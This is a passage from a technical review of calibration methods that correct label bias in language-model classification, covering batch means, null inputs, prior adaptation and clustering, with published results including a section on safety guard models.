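$$r_{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}\, r_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\, m_{n+1}$$

Here $m_{n+1}$ is the mean of the newest batch and $r_n$ is the running estimate before it. If the batches are all the same size, the running estimate is the mean over all inputs so far. The first few answers therefore depend on a noisy estimate, so the same review could get one label early in the stream and another later.

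If some labelled examples are available, the researcher can also adjust how much of the mean to subtract:

$$\text{corrected score} = s(y \mid x, C) - \gamma\, \bar{s}(y \mid C)$$

A strength γ of 0 leaves the model's answers unchanged, and a γ of 1 is ordinary batch calibration. Zhou and colleagues tried values between −5 and 5 and kept the one with the best accuracy on the labelled examples. This raised the average accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the small version of PaLM 2, from 74.3% to 75.3%.

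With two labels, changing γ only moves the decision threshold, so fitting γ is nearly the same as finding the best threshold on labelled data, and the unlabelled batch contributes very little. With three or more labels, the batch still matters because it determines the size of each label's offset relative to the others.

### Rotating or shifting the boundary

Zhou and colleagues also give a geometric account of the corrections. Plot every input as a point, with the score of label 0 on the horizontal axis and the score of label 1 on the vertical axis. Without a correction, the boundary between the two answers is the diagonal, where the scores are equal. Contextual calibration divides by the null reading $(\hat{p}_0, \hat{p}_1)$, which gives the boundary

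$$\frac{p_0}{\hat{p}_0} = \frac{p_1}{\hat{p}_1}$$

This is still a line through the origin but has a different slope, so the boundary has rotated. Subtraction gives

$$p_0 - p_1 = \hat{p}_0 - \hat{p}_1$$

which is parallel to the diagonal, so the boundary has shifted.

Dividing by the null reading and subtracting it set the same threshold when there are two labels and their probabilities add up to one, as in the GPT-3 example with "N/A". The two methods can disagree if the researcher doesn't rescale the probabilities to add up to one. For example, with a null reading of 0.8 and 0.2, an input with raw probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 gets label 0 by division (0.125 against 0.1) and label 1 by subtraction (−0.7 against −0.18).

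How a method moves the decision boundary also depends on the axes. On log-probability axes, dividing the probabilities becomes a subtraction, so contextual calibration shifts the boundary too. This is why Gundem and colleagues can describe all of these methods as shifts, while Zhou and colleagues describe contextual calibration as a rotation.

### Results on PaLM 2

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared all the corrections on the same 13 tasks where random task words had mixed results. PaLM 2 is now several generations old, so newer models should be tested separately. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The values for PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-L with one demonstration per class are means over five sets of demonstrations, and those in the other two columns come from single runs.

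| Correction | S, no demonstrations | S, one per class | M, one per class | L, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 75.2 |
| Placeholders | 59.4 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| Random task words | 58.9 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 76.9 |
| Clusters of outputs | 52.2 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 76.1 |
| Batch mean | 64.1 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 81.1 |

The batch mean has the best average in every column, but the size of the gain varies a lot. With one demonstration per class, the batch mean added 8 points for the small model and 6 for the large one, but it added only 1 point without demonstrations.

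The offsets behind these figures were calculated from whole test sets, which range from 56 inputs to more than 40,000. In a separate experiment with different batch sizes, about 10 unlabelled inputs were enough for strong performance. Some batches of ten may still work poorly, because even when two classes are equally common, about one random batch in nine will contain at least eight inputs of the same class.

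Zhou and colleagues also varied the label names and the template on the entailment task RTE. Calibrating with the batch mean improved accuracy for all ten pairs of label names they tried, some of them emoji, and raised the average from 71.4% to 81.2%. Across ten templates, the average rose only from 81.7% to 83.8%, and accuracy fell with two of them. So on this task the method seems better at removing vanilla-label bias than at making up for a poor template.

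### Bias and class mix in one number

Batch calibration can make a good model worse. For example, a model might classify ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative. It gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 for eight of the positive reviews, 0.7 for the ninth, and 0.1 for the negative one. All ten answers are right, and nothing suggests that the model is biased.

The batch mean is 0.80 for "Positive" and 0.20 for "Negative". Dividing each label's probability by its batch mean gives the review with a "Positive" probability of 0.7 a score of 0.7/0.8 = 0.88 for "Positive" and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "Negative", so the prediction changes from "Positive", which is correct, to "Negative". Averaging log-probabilities would be slightly worse, because it would raise the threshold for predicting "Positive" from 0.80 to 0.84.

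The reason is that the batch mean combines two things. Let π be the share of positive reviews, a the average probability of "Positive" over the positive reviews, and b the same average over the negative ones. Then

$$m = \pi a + (1 - \pi)\, b$$

In the example, a is 0.88 and b is 0.1. With nine positive reviews out of ten, m is 0.80. With five out of ten, m would be 0.49, and the same model would need almost no correction. Bias affects a and b, and the class mix affects π, but the researcher observes only m.

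Batch calibration can also miss a real bias. A model that leans towards "Negative" might give "Positive" an average probability of 0.6 on positive reviews and 0.1 on negative ones. If 80% of the batch is positive, the mean is 0.50, so batch calibration corrects nothing.

The published results show signs of this problem. For PaLM 2-S without demonstrations, accuracy fell on CB (from 85.7% to 67.9%), MRPC (69.1% to 65.0%), QQP (60.2% to 56.2%) and BoolQ (86.5% to 84.0%), and rose or stayed level on the other nine tasks. All four have unbalanced classes. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, and more than 60% of the question pairs in QQP are not paraphrases. BoolQ has more "yes" answers than "no", and one of CB's three labels is rare.

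This is only one run, and CB has 56 test inputs, so its 18-point drop amounts to ten answers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the correction were removing a real difference in class frequency. Fitting γ to labelled data also produced its two largest gains on CB and MRPC.

With one demonstration per class, calibrating with the batch mean improved PaLM 2-S on all four tasks, and by more than 30 points on CB. The method can therefore still help when the batch is unbalanced, if the model's bias is large enough to outweigh the error from the class mix.

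Batch calibration is most dangerous when the events to be detected are rare. *TriCalRAG* (2026) uses contextual and batch calibration to check whether label bias explains extremely lopsided predictions when detecting anomalies in system logs. If 2% of log entries were anomalous, a flawless classifier would have a batch mean of 0.02 for "anomalous". Batch calibration would then lower the threshold for that label from 0.5 to 0.02, and a normal entry with a 3% probability of being anomalous would be flagged.

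### Correcting towards known proportions

The obvious remedy is to put the class mix back in. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, do so with the same kind of ratio as *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, but take the batch mean as the model's prior. With π(y) for the proportion of each class that they expect in the task,

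$$\tilde{P}(y \mid x, C) \propto P(y \mid x, C)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\bar{P}(y \mid C)}$$

If π(y) is the same for every label, the formula is batch calibration with averaged probabilities. In the example above, the correct proportions are 0.9 and 0.1, so the formula multiplies the probability of "Positive" by 0.9/0.8 and that of "Negative" by 0.1/0.2. After the results are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of "Positive" rises from 0.7 to 0.84 for the review at 0.7 and from 0.1 to 0.2 for the negative review, and all ten answers stay correct.

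After one division, the corrected probabilities of "Positive" in the example average 0.59, instead of the 0.5 required by a target of equal proportions. Estienne and colleagues therefore also test a version that repeats the adjustment until the averages match the target. In the example, this would move the threshold from 0.80 to 0.86. They show that the repeated version is equivalent to fitting the offsets by logistic regression on labelled data. The two versions had similar error rates.

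The experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on four datasets. With 600 unlabelled texts, prior adaptation consistently beat calibration with placeholders. Using the class proportions instead of assuming equal ones helped on TREC, where 28% of the questions ask for a description and only 2% for an abbreviation. On the other three datasets, the classes are nearly balanced, and assuming equal proportions worked at least as well.

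The proportions in these experiments came from counting labels in a sample, and small samples gave poor estimates. On DBPedia, which has 14 classes, the correction did worse than no correction when the sample had fewer than 80 texts.

Can one estimate the proportions without many labels? If a few labelled examples provide a and b, the formula for the batch mean can be solved for the share of positives:

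$$\pi = \frac{m - b}{a - b}$$

Black-box shift estimation, a standard technique, applies this principle to predicted labels instead of probabilities. The estimate of π is unreliable when the model barely separates the classes, because a − b is then small and small errors in the averages become large errors in π. If a − b is 0.1, an error of 0.05 in m changes the estimate of π by 0.5.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports that this technique and a related one were extremely unstable when the demonstrations were the only labelled data, and often performed worse than no correction. The difficulty was estimating the proportions, since the model's scores were good. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, GPT-2 XL ranked a random positive review above a random negative one more than 95% of the time, but its F1 score barely reached 0.8. A better threshold could have recovered most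 of that difference.

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) assigns a fixed share of the inputs in a batch to each label, choosing the assignment with the highest total log-probability. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a model gives two inputs probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 for label 1. Without correction, both inputs get label 2. The method has to give label 1 to one of them, and it chooses the input at 0.4 because that gives the higher total. With two labels, this is equivalent to sorting the inputs by their log-odds for label 1 and giving that label to the required share at the top of the list.

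They tested it on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, using either the true class proportions or proportions estimated from ten labelled examples per class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No correction | Estimated proportions | True proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.0 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| CivilComments | 48.4 | 55.8 | 81.4 |
| GenderBias | 84.1 | 87.8 | 91.9 |
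| HateXplain | 30.9 | 35.2 | 34.3 |

On a very unbalanced dataset, the class proportions alone can produce high accuracy. If 90% of comments are harmless, labelling a random 90% of them harmless and the rest toxic is right 82% of the time. Most comments in CivilComments are not toxic, so the jump in accuracy to 81.4% on that dataset may have little to do with the model.

The Amazon reviews appear to be unbalanced too. Shin and colleagues also tested prior matching, which adjusts a weight for each label until the predictions have the stated proportions. (Liusie and colleagues use the null input in place of a method with the same name when they have no unlabelled texts.) In Shin and colleagues' test, accuracy on the Amazon reviews averaged 58.8% with a standard deviation of 46.4 points, so some runs must have been almost entirely right and others almost entirely wrong. Most likely, each run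 gave nearly every review the same label, and nearly all the reviews belong to one class.

Using estimated class proportions can substantially reduce accuracy when there are many classes. On SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, they lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, from 47.1% to 25.6%. The true proportions raised it to 54.1%.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the researcher can shuffle the options so that every letter is equally likely to be correct. Under these conditions, Shin and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b on ARC-Challenge from 36.0% to 45.5%. The 13-billion-parameter version had a much weaker preference for particular letters, and its accuracy barely changed, going from 62.9% to 62.8%.

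### Clusters instead of a mean

In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) try to find where each class lies among the model's outputs. They represent each unlabelled input by the log-probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels, and fit one Gaussian cluster per class, each with its own centre, shape and weight. They then match clusters to labels so that, overall, each cluster has high log-probabilities for its own label. A new input gets the label of the cluster in which its log-probabilities are most likely. Because the clusters can have different shapes, the boundaries between them are usually curved.

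In principle this solves the problem of class mix. A batch with nine positive reviews and one negative has a large cluster and a small one. The imbalance changes the clusters' weights, which Han and colleagues discard when they classify new inputs, but not their positions. In tests on two datasets, accuracy was highest with balanced batches but stayed above that of contextual calibration even with the most unbalanced ones. Across five models and nine datasets, the method scored on average 13 points higher than uncorrected answers and 6 points higher than contextual calibration.

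The method's weakness is that the fitting algorithm can settle on different clusters depending on where it starts. Han and colleagues therefore run it 100 times and keep the clusters that match the labels best, instead of the usual choice, those that fit the outputs best. With GPT-J and eight demonstrations, this raised accuracy on DBPedia from 83.8% to 95.1%, so the best-fitting clusters evidently often did not correspond to the classes.

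The method was erratic on PaLM 2. Zhou and colleagues report that it lowered the large model's accuracy on BoolQ from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across sets of demonstrations. They also found that it needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs to become stable. Their comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to the method, because they fitted its clusters on the test sets, and four of the 13 test sets have only 56 to 408 inputs.

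A shortage of data cannot explain the failure on BoolQ, which has 3,270 examples. The algorithm may have separated confident answers from hesitant ones rather than "yes" from "no". Nothing in the fitting favours the second division over the first, and choosing among 100 attempts only helps if at least one of them found the right division.

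## When the null input is itself informative

Unlike the batch mean, a null reading does not depend on the mix of classes in the test data. But it equals the label prior only if the null input favours no label, and in several published cases the null input clearly favoured one. The log-odds of a null reading equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio of the null input, so the correction includes any evidence in the null input.

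Suppose the prior odds of "Positive" and "Negative" are even, and a placeholder is twice as probable under "Negative" as under "Positive". The log-odds of "Positive" given the placeholder are 0 + log(1/2) = −0.69, so the null reading for "Positive" is 33%. Suppose the model also gives a lukewarm review a 40% probability of being "Positive". Its answer is "Negative", which needs no correction because the model has no bias. Dividing each label's probability by its null reading gives 0.40/0.33 = 1.2 for "Positive" and 0.60/0.67 = 0.9 for "Negative", which wrongly changes the answer to "Positive". The same error occurs for every review with a "Positive" probability between 33% and 50%.

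The sum also holds for the log-odds of a real input x. Subtracting one from the other cancels the prior:

$$\text{corrected log-odds}(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid y_1, C)}{P(x \mid y_2, C)} - \log\frac{P(x_0 \mid y_1, C)}{P(x_0 \mid y_2, C)}$$

The correction removes the prior whichever null input the researcher picks, but it also subtracts the evidence in that input. In effect, the corrected model labels a review "Positive" if it is more positive than "N/A". This biases the answers away from the label the null input favours, so a placeholder that favours "Negative" produces too many "Positive" answers.

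### "N/A" in sentiment tasks

This may be why correcting with "N/A" tilted GPT-J towards "positive" in the experiments of Fei and colleagues. Dividing by the null reading raises the probability of "positive" only if the null reading for "positive" is below one half. GPT-J therefore leaned towards "negative" on "N/A", and the correction moved its answers in the wrong direction.

If each "N/A" adds a little evidence for "negative", that would explain why a longer string of them made the bias worse. If one "N/A" is 1.1 times as probable under "negative" as under the other label, and the repetitions count independently, ten of them are 2.6 times as probable, and the null reading drops from 48% to 28%. The repetitions are not actually independent, because a model that has seen five "N/A"s will expect a sixth under either label. Perhaps "N/A" seems negative because it stands for "not available"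 or "not applicable", but nobody has tested this.

### Tasks that compare two texts

The losses are larger when the input has two parts. In QNLI, each input is a question and a sentence, and the model must decide whether the sentence answers the question. If it does, the pair is labeled entailment. The table shows PaLM 2's accuracy, in percent, on QNLI and four other entailment tasks in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with one demonstration per class.

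| Task | Small model: no correction | Placeholder | Random task words | Large model: no correction | Placeholder | Random task words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 |
| CB | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 92.9 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| MNLI | 68.5 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| RTE | 80.9 | 79.8 | 76.8 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 46.2 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 63.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |

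On QNLI, the placeholder lowered the small model's score by 24 points, to not far above chance. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the template, which puts "N/A" in both slots. The model may treat the second "N/A" as following from the first because the two are identical, and so lean towards "entailment". When the null input is random words, they suspect the model finds spurious relations between those words and the demonstrations.

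The explanation for "N/A" implies that the correction should produce fewer "entailment" answers, because it divides by a null reading that favours "entailment". But Zhou and colleagues plot the model's corrected scores and describe its predictions as biased towards entailment. By the formula above, that bias requires a null input that favours "not entailment". This is also plausible, because neither "N/A" nor a random string of words answers a question. Publishing the null reading would show which label it favours. Either way, the null input was informative enough to ruin a classifier that needed almost no correction (calibrating with the batch mean raised its accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.5%).

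A better null input is hard to find for tasks whose label describes a relation between two texts, because any two strings have some relation. Identical strings suggest a paraphrase or an entailment, and unrelated strings suggest the opposite. A neutral pair would have to lie somewhere in between, but a researcher cannot identify one by looking.

The placeholder lowered the small model's accuracy on all seven entailment tasks but raised the large model's accuracy on six of them, possibly because the large model had a strong bias of its own and even a poor estimate of it removed part of it. On QNLI, the placeholder raised the large model's accuracy by only 5 points, while the batch mean raised it by 23, to 87.9%. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a null input is content-free.

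### Labels that fit an empty input

In some tasks, one label is the correct answer to an empty input. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to contextual calibration in *LAMPO*. If one of the labels is "neutral", "non-hate" or "non-offensive", the model will likely give it a good deal of probability when the input is "N/A". Contextual calibration treats this probability as bias and penalises the label.

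Suppose, with invented numbers, that the null reading is 0.2 for "negative", 0.6 for "neutral" and 0.2 for "positive", and that a neutral tweet gets 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the same order. Dividing by the null reading gives 1.5, 0.83 and 1.0, so the correct answer drops from first to last.

Qin and colleagues tested Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-trained model, with five demonstrations per class:

| Task | Measure | No correction | Placeholder |
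|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | macro-F1 | 54.5 | 30.7 |
| Offensive language | macro-F1 | 80.6 | 59.8 |
| Irony | F1 for "irony" | 87.9 | 63.6 |
| Tweets, three sentiments | accuracy | 59.0 | 50.5 |
| Laptop reviews, three sentiments | accuracy | 76.3 | 71.9 |
| SST-5, five sentiments | accuracy | 33.1 | 53.4 |

The irony score of 63.6 fits the explanation well, since it is what one would expect if the correction had pushed nearly every tweet towards "irony". A model that always answers "irony" gets an F1 of 66.7 if half of the tweets are ironic, while one that never does gets zero. The score for hate speech is also about what a constant answer would get.

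SST-5 is an exception, because the correction added 20 points even though the dataset has a "neutral" label. Qin and colleagues attribute this to how they obtained the answers. Without the correction, the model wrote its answer freely and sometimes made errors, whereas contextual calibration compares the probabilities of the listed labels. This difference affects every row of the table, so some of the losses may also come from comparing label probabilities rather than from the null input. Testing label probabilities without the correction would separate the two effects, but the experiment doesn't include that condition.

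He et al. argue that a null input has no sentiment at all, rather than a neutral one, and support this with a plot of the model's internal representations. But a model can represent two kinds of input differently and still give them the same label. A classifier has to divide its probability among the available labels, and if none means "no information", "neutral" may be the closest.

### Blank prompts and safety classifiers

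Guard models are language models trained to classify a user's prompt, or a chatbot's reply, as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave six of them two prompts, a single space and the word "unsafe". They used the reading for the space as the null reading in contextual calibration. They judged the result by the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, so a perfect score is zero. The errors in the table are means over seven datasets, and all the figures are percentages.

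| Guard model | "Safe" for a space | "Safe" for "unsafe" | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 14.4 | 24.1 |

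Liu and colleagues regard these readings as evidence of a persistent contextual bias, but they also argue that a blank chatbot reply should logically count as safe. By the same logic, a blank prompt is safe too, and WildGuard's 99.5% is close to the right answer. A blank prompt contains no harmful request, so its likelihood ratio in the identity should strongly favour "safe", and we cannot tell from the null reading how much of the 99.5% is prior.

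If most of WildGuard's null reading is evidence, dividing by it does a lot of damage. After the division, a prompt counts as safe only if the model gives "safe" a probability above 99.5%. A prompt at 99% would score 0.99/0.995 ≈ 0.995 for "safe" and 0.01/0.005 = 2 for "unsafe", so the guard would block it.

The results for individual datasets suggest this happened. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the correction lowered WildGuard's calibration error from 6.3 to 0.1, because "unsafe" is the right answer there and the correction pushed its probability close to 1. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the error rose from 33.8 to 58.7. Llama-Guard2's average error improved, but its error also fell on HarmBench, from 30.3 to 14.8, and rose on the moderation dataset, from 13.7 to 39.4. The average gains in the table therefore depend on how many of the seven datasets consist mostly of harmful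 prompts.

Within one model, the prior is the same for both inputs, so the difference in log-odds between the two readings measures only the difference in evidence. In the column for the word "unsafe", the log-odds fall by 2.6 for Llama-Guard and by 2.9 for WildGuard. The two models therefore respond to the word about equally strongly, even though one model's reading drops by 57 points and the other's by less than 8.

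Classifying replies adds another difficulty, because the input contains both a prompt and a reply, and the null reading depends on which of these the researcher leaves blank. When both were blank, Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" a probability of 98.8%. When only the reply was blank, the average probability was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. In reply classification, contextual calibration increased the average calibration error of seven of the nine guard models tested.

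### Does a content-free input exist?

These failures raise the general objection that no input is content-free. In training text, "N/A" appears mostly in forms and tables, where it marks a missing value or a question that doesn't apply. An empty slot is also informative, because it is unusual. People seldom publish a review with no text, so whatever a model has learned about the label that follows an empty review comes from odd cases, such as a star rating without a comment or a page that a program copied badly.

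Taken literally, the objection is almost certainly false. An input is content-free if its reading equals the label prior, and the prior is a weighted average of the readings over all inputs. With two labels, some inputs must have readings at or above the prior, and some at or below it. Among the many possible inputs, a few will come extremely close. If a model's prior for "Positive" is 0.6, a review like "Good cast, weak plot" might also have a reading of 0.6, which would make it content-free in the technical sense even though it describes the film. With many labels, an input has to match the prior on all of them at once, which is harder but not impossible.

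The objection is still right that no single string works for every task. A blank input may well be neutral between "Sports" and "Business", but hardly between "hate" and "non-hate", because a label that means the absence of something correctly describes an empty text.

Random words seem a better candidate, and one recent result partly supports them. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how strongly a model's next-token predictions rely on general word frequencies. Llama models rely on these frequencies less as a coherent Wikipedia passage continues and provides more information about what comes next. When the tokens of each passage were shuffled, Llama-3.2-1B continued to rely heavily on word frequencies. Shuffled text is therefore nearly empty for predicting the next word, but it may still be informative for choosing a label, as GPT-J's strong lean towards "hate" on random words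 from tweets shows.

### What the replies defend

Defenders of null inputs have three replies. It matters whether they are defending the null reading as an estimate of the model's prior or just the correction, which only has to improve the answers.

Zhao and colleagues, Fei and colleagues and He and colleagues all average over several null inputs, but this helps only when the inputs err in different directions. In most of the failures above, the usual placeholders would all err in the same direction. "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string are all free of hatred and safe, and any of them makes an identical pair when it fills both slots. Averaging more such strings would make the estimate more precise without removing the error they share.

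Zhao and colleagues also point out that many null inputs work, since all nine in their comparison improved accuracy. This supports using the correction on film reviews and news topics, where no label obviously fits an empty text. It is only weak support for the estimate of the model's default prior, because the gains differed widely in size.

The most convincing reply is that a correction needs only a useful threshold, not the true prior. In the earlier example, the placeholder gave an estimate of 33% when the prior was 50%. If the model also gives every real review too low a probability of "Positive", so that the best threshold is 33% rather than 50%, the two errors cancel. The correction then uses the best threshold even though its estimate of the prior is wrong. Liusie and colleagues take a similar view of the goal. They reweight the labels until the average probabilities over real inputs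 are equal, and find that performance then correlates strongly with that of the best possible thresholds. This test compares accuracies, so the weights do not have to match the model's preferences without any input.

An estimate of the prior can also fail to be the most useful threshold. When Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to choose how much of the batch mean to subtract, the small PaLM 2's accuracy on CB rose from 75.0% to 83.9%, so subtracting the whole estimate was not the best correction. Defending the null reading as a useful threshold therefore justifies contextual calibration as an engineering method, but it means giving up the claim that the reading measures the prior. The threshold also has to be tested on each task, since it made results worse on QNLI.

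### Checks on a null input

A researcher can detect many of these problems without a large labelled dataset. All of the following checks require access to label probabilities.

**Agreement across null inputs.** This check compares the log-odds from several quite different null inputs, with the context held fixed. Three placeholders are not enough because they resemble each other. A better set would include "N/A", a string of random letters, random English words and random task words, some as long as a typical input. For a task with two texts, it should include both identical and unrelated pairs. If the log-odds differ, at least some of these inputs are not content-free.

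Disagreement between null inputs matters more when it changes the answers to many real inputs. Suppose the offsets range from −0.7 to 0.3. Correcting with the lowest offset and correcting with the highest will give different answers only for real inputs whose log-odds lie between those values. If 2% of real inputs fall in that range, the choice of null input hardly affects the answers. If 30% do, the researcher has no good reason to trust any one of the corrections. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since null inputs that share an error also agree. For example, a guard model might give "safe" the same high probability for every harmless string.

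To separate a preference for a label word from evidence in the null input, one can repeat the null reading with the label names swapped in the demonstrations, so that good reviews are labeled "Negative" and bad ones "Positive". The swap leaves the preference for the word "Positive" unchanged, but evidence for good reviews now favors "Negative". If v is the preference for "Positive" and e is the evidence for good reviews, both in log-odds, and the two add up, then the log-odds of "Positive" are v + e with the original names and v − e with the swapped names. Half the sum of the two readings is v, and half the difference is e.

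Suppose that, given "N/A", the model assigns "Positive" a probability of 40% with the original label names and 75% with the names swapped. The log-odds are −0.41 and 1.10, so v is 0.35 and e is −0.75. The model is slightly biased towards the word "Positive", but "N/A" counts as stronger evidence of a bad review, so the original names alone would have suggested a bias towards "Negative".

Majority and recency bias complicate this check. If the last demonstration is a bad review, swapping the names also changes the last label in the prompt from "Negative" to "Positive", so recency bias affects e. The researcher should therefore use balanced demonstrations and average over orders in which each class comes last equally often.

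The model also has to follow the swapped names. Fei and colleagues mention this ability as a feature of the very largest models, so a smaller one may ignore the demonstrations and rely on the words' usual meanings. Using arbitrary names such as "X" and "Y", then swapping them, avoids this conflict but also changes the task. Finding the null input neutral between arbitrary names therefore does not show that it is neutral between the real ones.

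One check is to compare the null reading with the batch mean in the same context. If the classes are about equally common and the two values differ a lot, the null reading is a poor guide to the model's lean on this task. On QNLI, this check would have exposed the problem without any labels, because the two offsets must have given different answers to at least a quarter of the questions to produce accuracies of 82.5% and 56.9%.

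The comparison is misleading if the classes are unbalanced. On HarmBench, correcting WildGuard with the batch mean raised its calibration error from 6.3 to 30.6, presumably because the average over harmful requests correctly favours "unsafe". Liu and colleagues suspect that unbalanced datasets also explain why the batch mean did worse than the blank prompt for most guard models.

If there are no unlabelled inputs or the class mix is unknown, the leave-one-out average of Reif and Schwartz can replace the batch mean. It needs a fairly large number of demonstrations. Each of its readings also comes from a context with one fewer demonstration than the real context, so a small difference from the null reading proves little.

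## Tests of the corrections on newer models

Most of the experiments so far used models from 2023 or earlier. Four studies from 2026 apply the corrections to newer models, mostly open ones with 8 to 22 billion parameters, because researchers can read token probabilities from those. The placeholder correction fails on at least some tasks in all four studies, and their results for the batch mean conflict.

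### "Circle" and "square" as label names

Guo and Yuan studied what they call label collapse, in which a model gives the same label whatever the input. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base generate text from left to right, like most of the models discussed so far. The other three are diffusion language models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over several passes. These are LLaDA-8B-Base, its chat version LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and iLLaDA-8B-Base, which its developers trained separately on more text.

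The prompts contained up to 30 demonstrations, each a sentence followed by "Answer:" and a label name. The label names came from 20 pairs of words. Some fit the task, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and others were arbitrary, such as "fast" for good reviews and "slow" for bad ones. Every setting used 200 test inputs, half from each class.

With "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost regardless of the input. In 170 of 172 settings with at least four demonstrations, "circle" made up more than 80% of the answers. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked for every model. On a balanced test set, a model that always answers "circle" is right half of the time, like a model that guesses at random, but the log-odds can distinguish the two. When they were above 3 or below −3, the answers had collapsed onto one label in 92.5% of cases.

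The majority and recency biases found in GPT-3 don't explain these results. The models collapsed even when both labels were equally common in the prompt. When Guo and Yuan alternated the labels, adding a demonstration changed which label came last, and where this affected the answers, the models favoured the label that didn't come last.

### Do readings without demonstrations predict the collapse?

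Guo and Yuan also measured the lean in two ways before showing the models any demonstrations. The first kept the test inputs and removed only the demonstrations. The second, the empty-context reading, also removed the test input, leaving only the answer slot in the prompt. They then checked whether each lean was toward the label that the model later collapsed to, and compared this with a simple guess based on word frequency.

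| Prediction | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Lean on test inputs without demonstrations | 33 of 45 |
| Empty-context reading | 28 of 37 |
| The more frequent word in ordinary text | 7 of 14 |

The totals differ because the empty-context reading works only with one-token label names, and the frequency test covers only pairs with one word at least 2.5 times as common as the other. When the lean was strong (log-odds beyond 1 in either direction), the first two predictions were right more often, in 24 of 29 and 18 of 21 cases respectively. Word frequency predicted no better than chance, which is some evidence, though from only 14 cases, against common token bias as the explanation.

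I think these figures make the readings look more useful than they are. In the published results for eight demonstrations with alternating labels, 48 of the 52 collapses went to the first word of the pair ("circle", "fast", "kind"), so always picking the first word would probably have beaten both readings. That word also labels the first demonstration and the positive class, so the collapse could come from the word itself, its place in the prompt or its meaning. Labeling the bad reviews "circle" instead would help separate these causes.

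The readings also do little to predict whether a model will collapse at all. Without demonstrations, the average probability of "positive" against "negative" was 0.77 for LLaDA-Base, 0.70 for iLLaDA and 0.56 for LLaDA-Instruct. With demonstrations, LLaDA-Base and LLaDA-Instruct both collapsed towards "positive", although LLaDA-Instruct had started with the weakest preference for it. iLLaDA classified 87% to 96% of the reviews correctly.

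Demonstrations can reverse a model's default preference. With "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, iLLaDA initially gave "safe" a probability of 0.61. With four or more demonstrations, it never answered "safe" in any of the 51 settings, although half of the inputs were safe. Correcting for the initial probability would have pushed the model further towards "unsafe".

The readings predict even less when there are more labels. Guo and Yuan ran a second experiment on news topics with seven models and sets of four label names, such as "north", "south", "east" and "west". The label a model favoured without demonstrations was the one it later collapsed to in 144 of 435 cases, or 33%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

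In 47 of 50 settings without demonstrations, the models wrote either label in at most 2% of their answers. The log-odds in those settings compare two words that the model was very unlikely to write, which is another reason not to read too much into the lean without demonstrations.

### Which corrections repair a collapse

Guo and Yuan compared the corrections on 86 combinations of model and label pair, each with eight demonstrations. The answers had collapsed in 45 of them and not in the other 41. (These 45 collapses come from a different count than the 45 in the table above.) A collapse counted as repaired if the correction brought the first label's share back to between 20% and 80%.

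The placeholder correction, which subtracts the null reading, repaired 16 of the 45 collapsed cases and unbalanced 2 of the 41 healthy ones. A variant of Holtzman and colleagues' ratio, which subtracts the log-odds for the same input without demonstrations, repaired 4 and unbalanced 5. It does badly because it removes the input's evidence along with the bias. For example, if a glowing review raises the log-odds by 2 both with and without demonstrations, the subtraction cancels that increase. Guo and Yuan also tried the length-normalised correction from *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* on 15 collapsed cases, and it repaired none.

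The batch mean rebalanced all 45 cases, which Guo and Yuan call the formal signature of a bias that doesn't depend on the input. I don't think it shows that, because for almost any list of scores, even pure noise, some offset puts half of them above zero and half below. The mean is usually close enough to that offset to give each label a share between 20% and 80%. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 cases, which is more informative because it requires scores that still separate good reviews from bad ones. In the other nine, the model gave both labels about equally often, but its scores no longer distinguished good reviews from bad ones.

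The test also favours the batch mean because the inputs were split evenly between the two classes, so the class mix could not distort the offset. Guo and Yuan regard the batch mean as a probe for locating the bias rather than a fix for deployed systems, because it needs the test batch.

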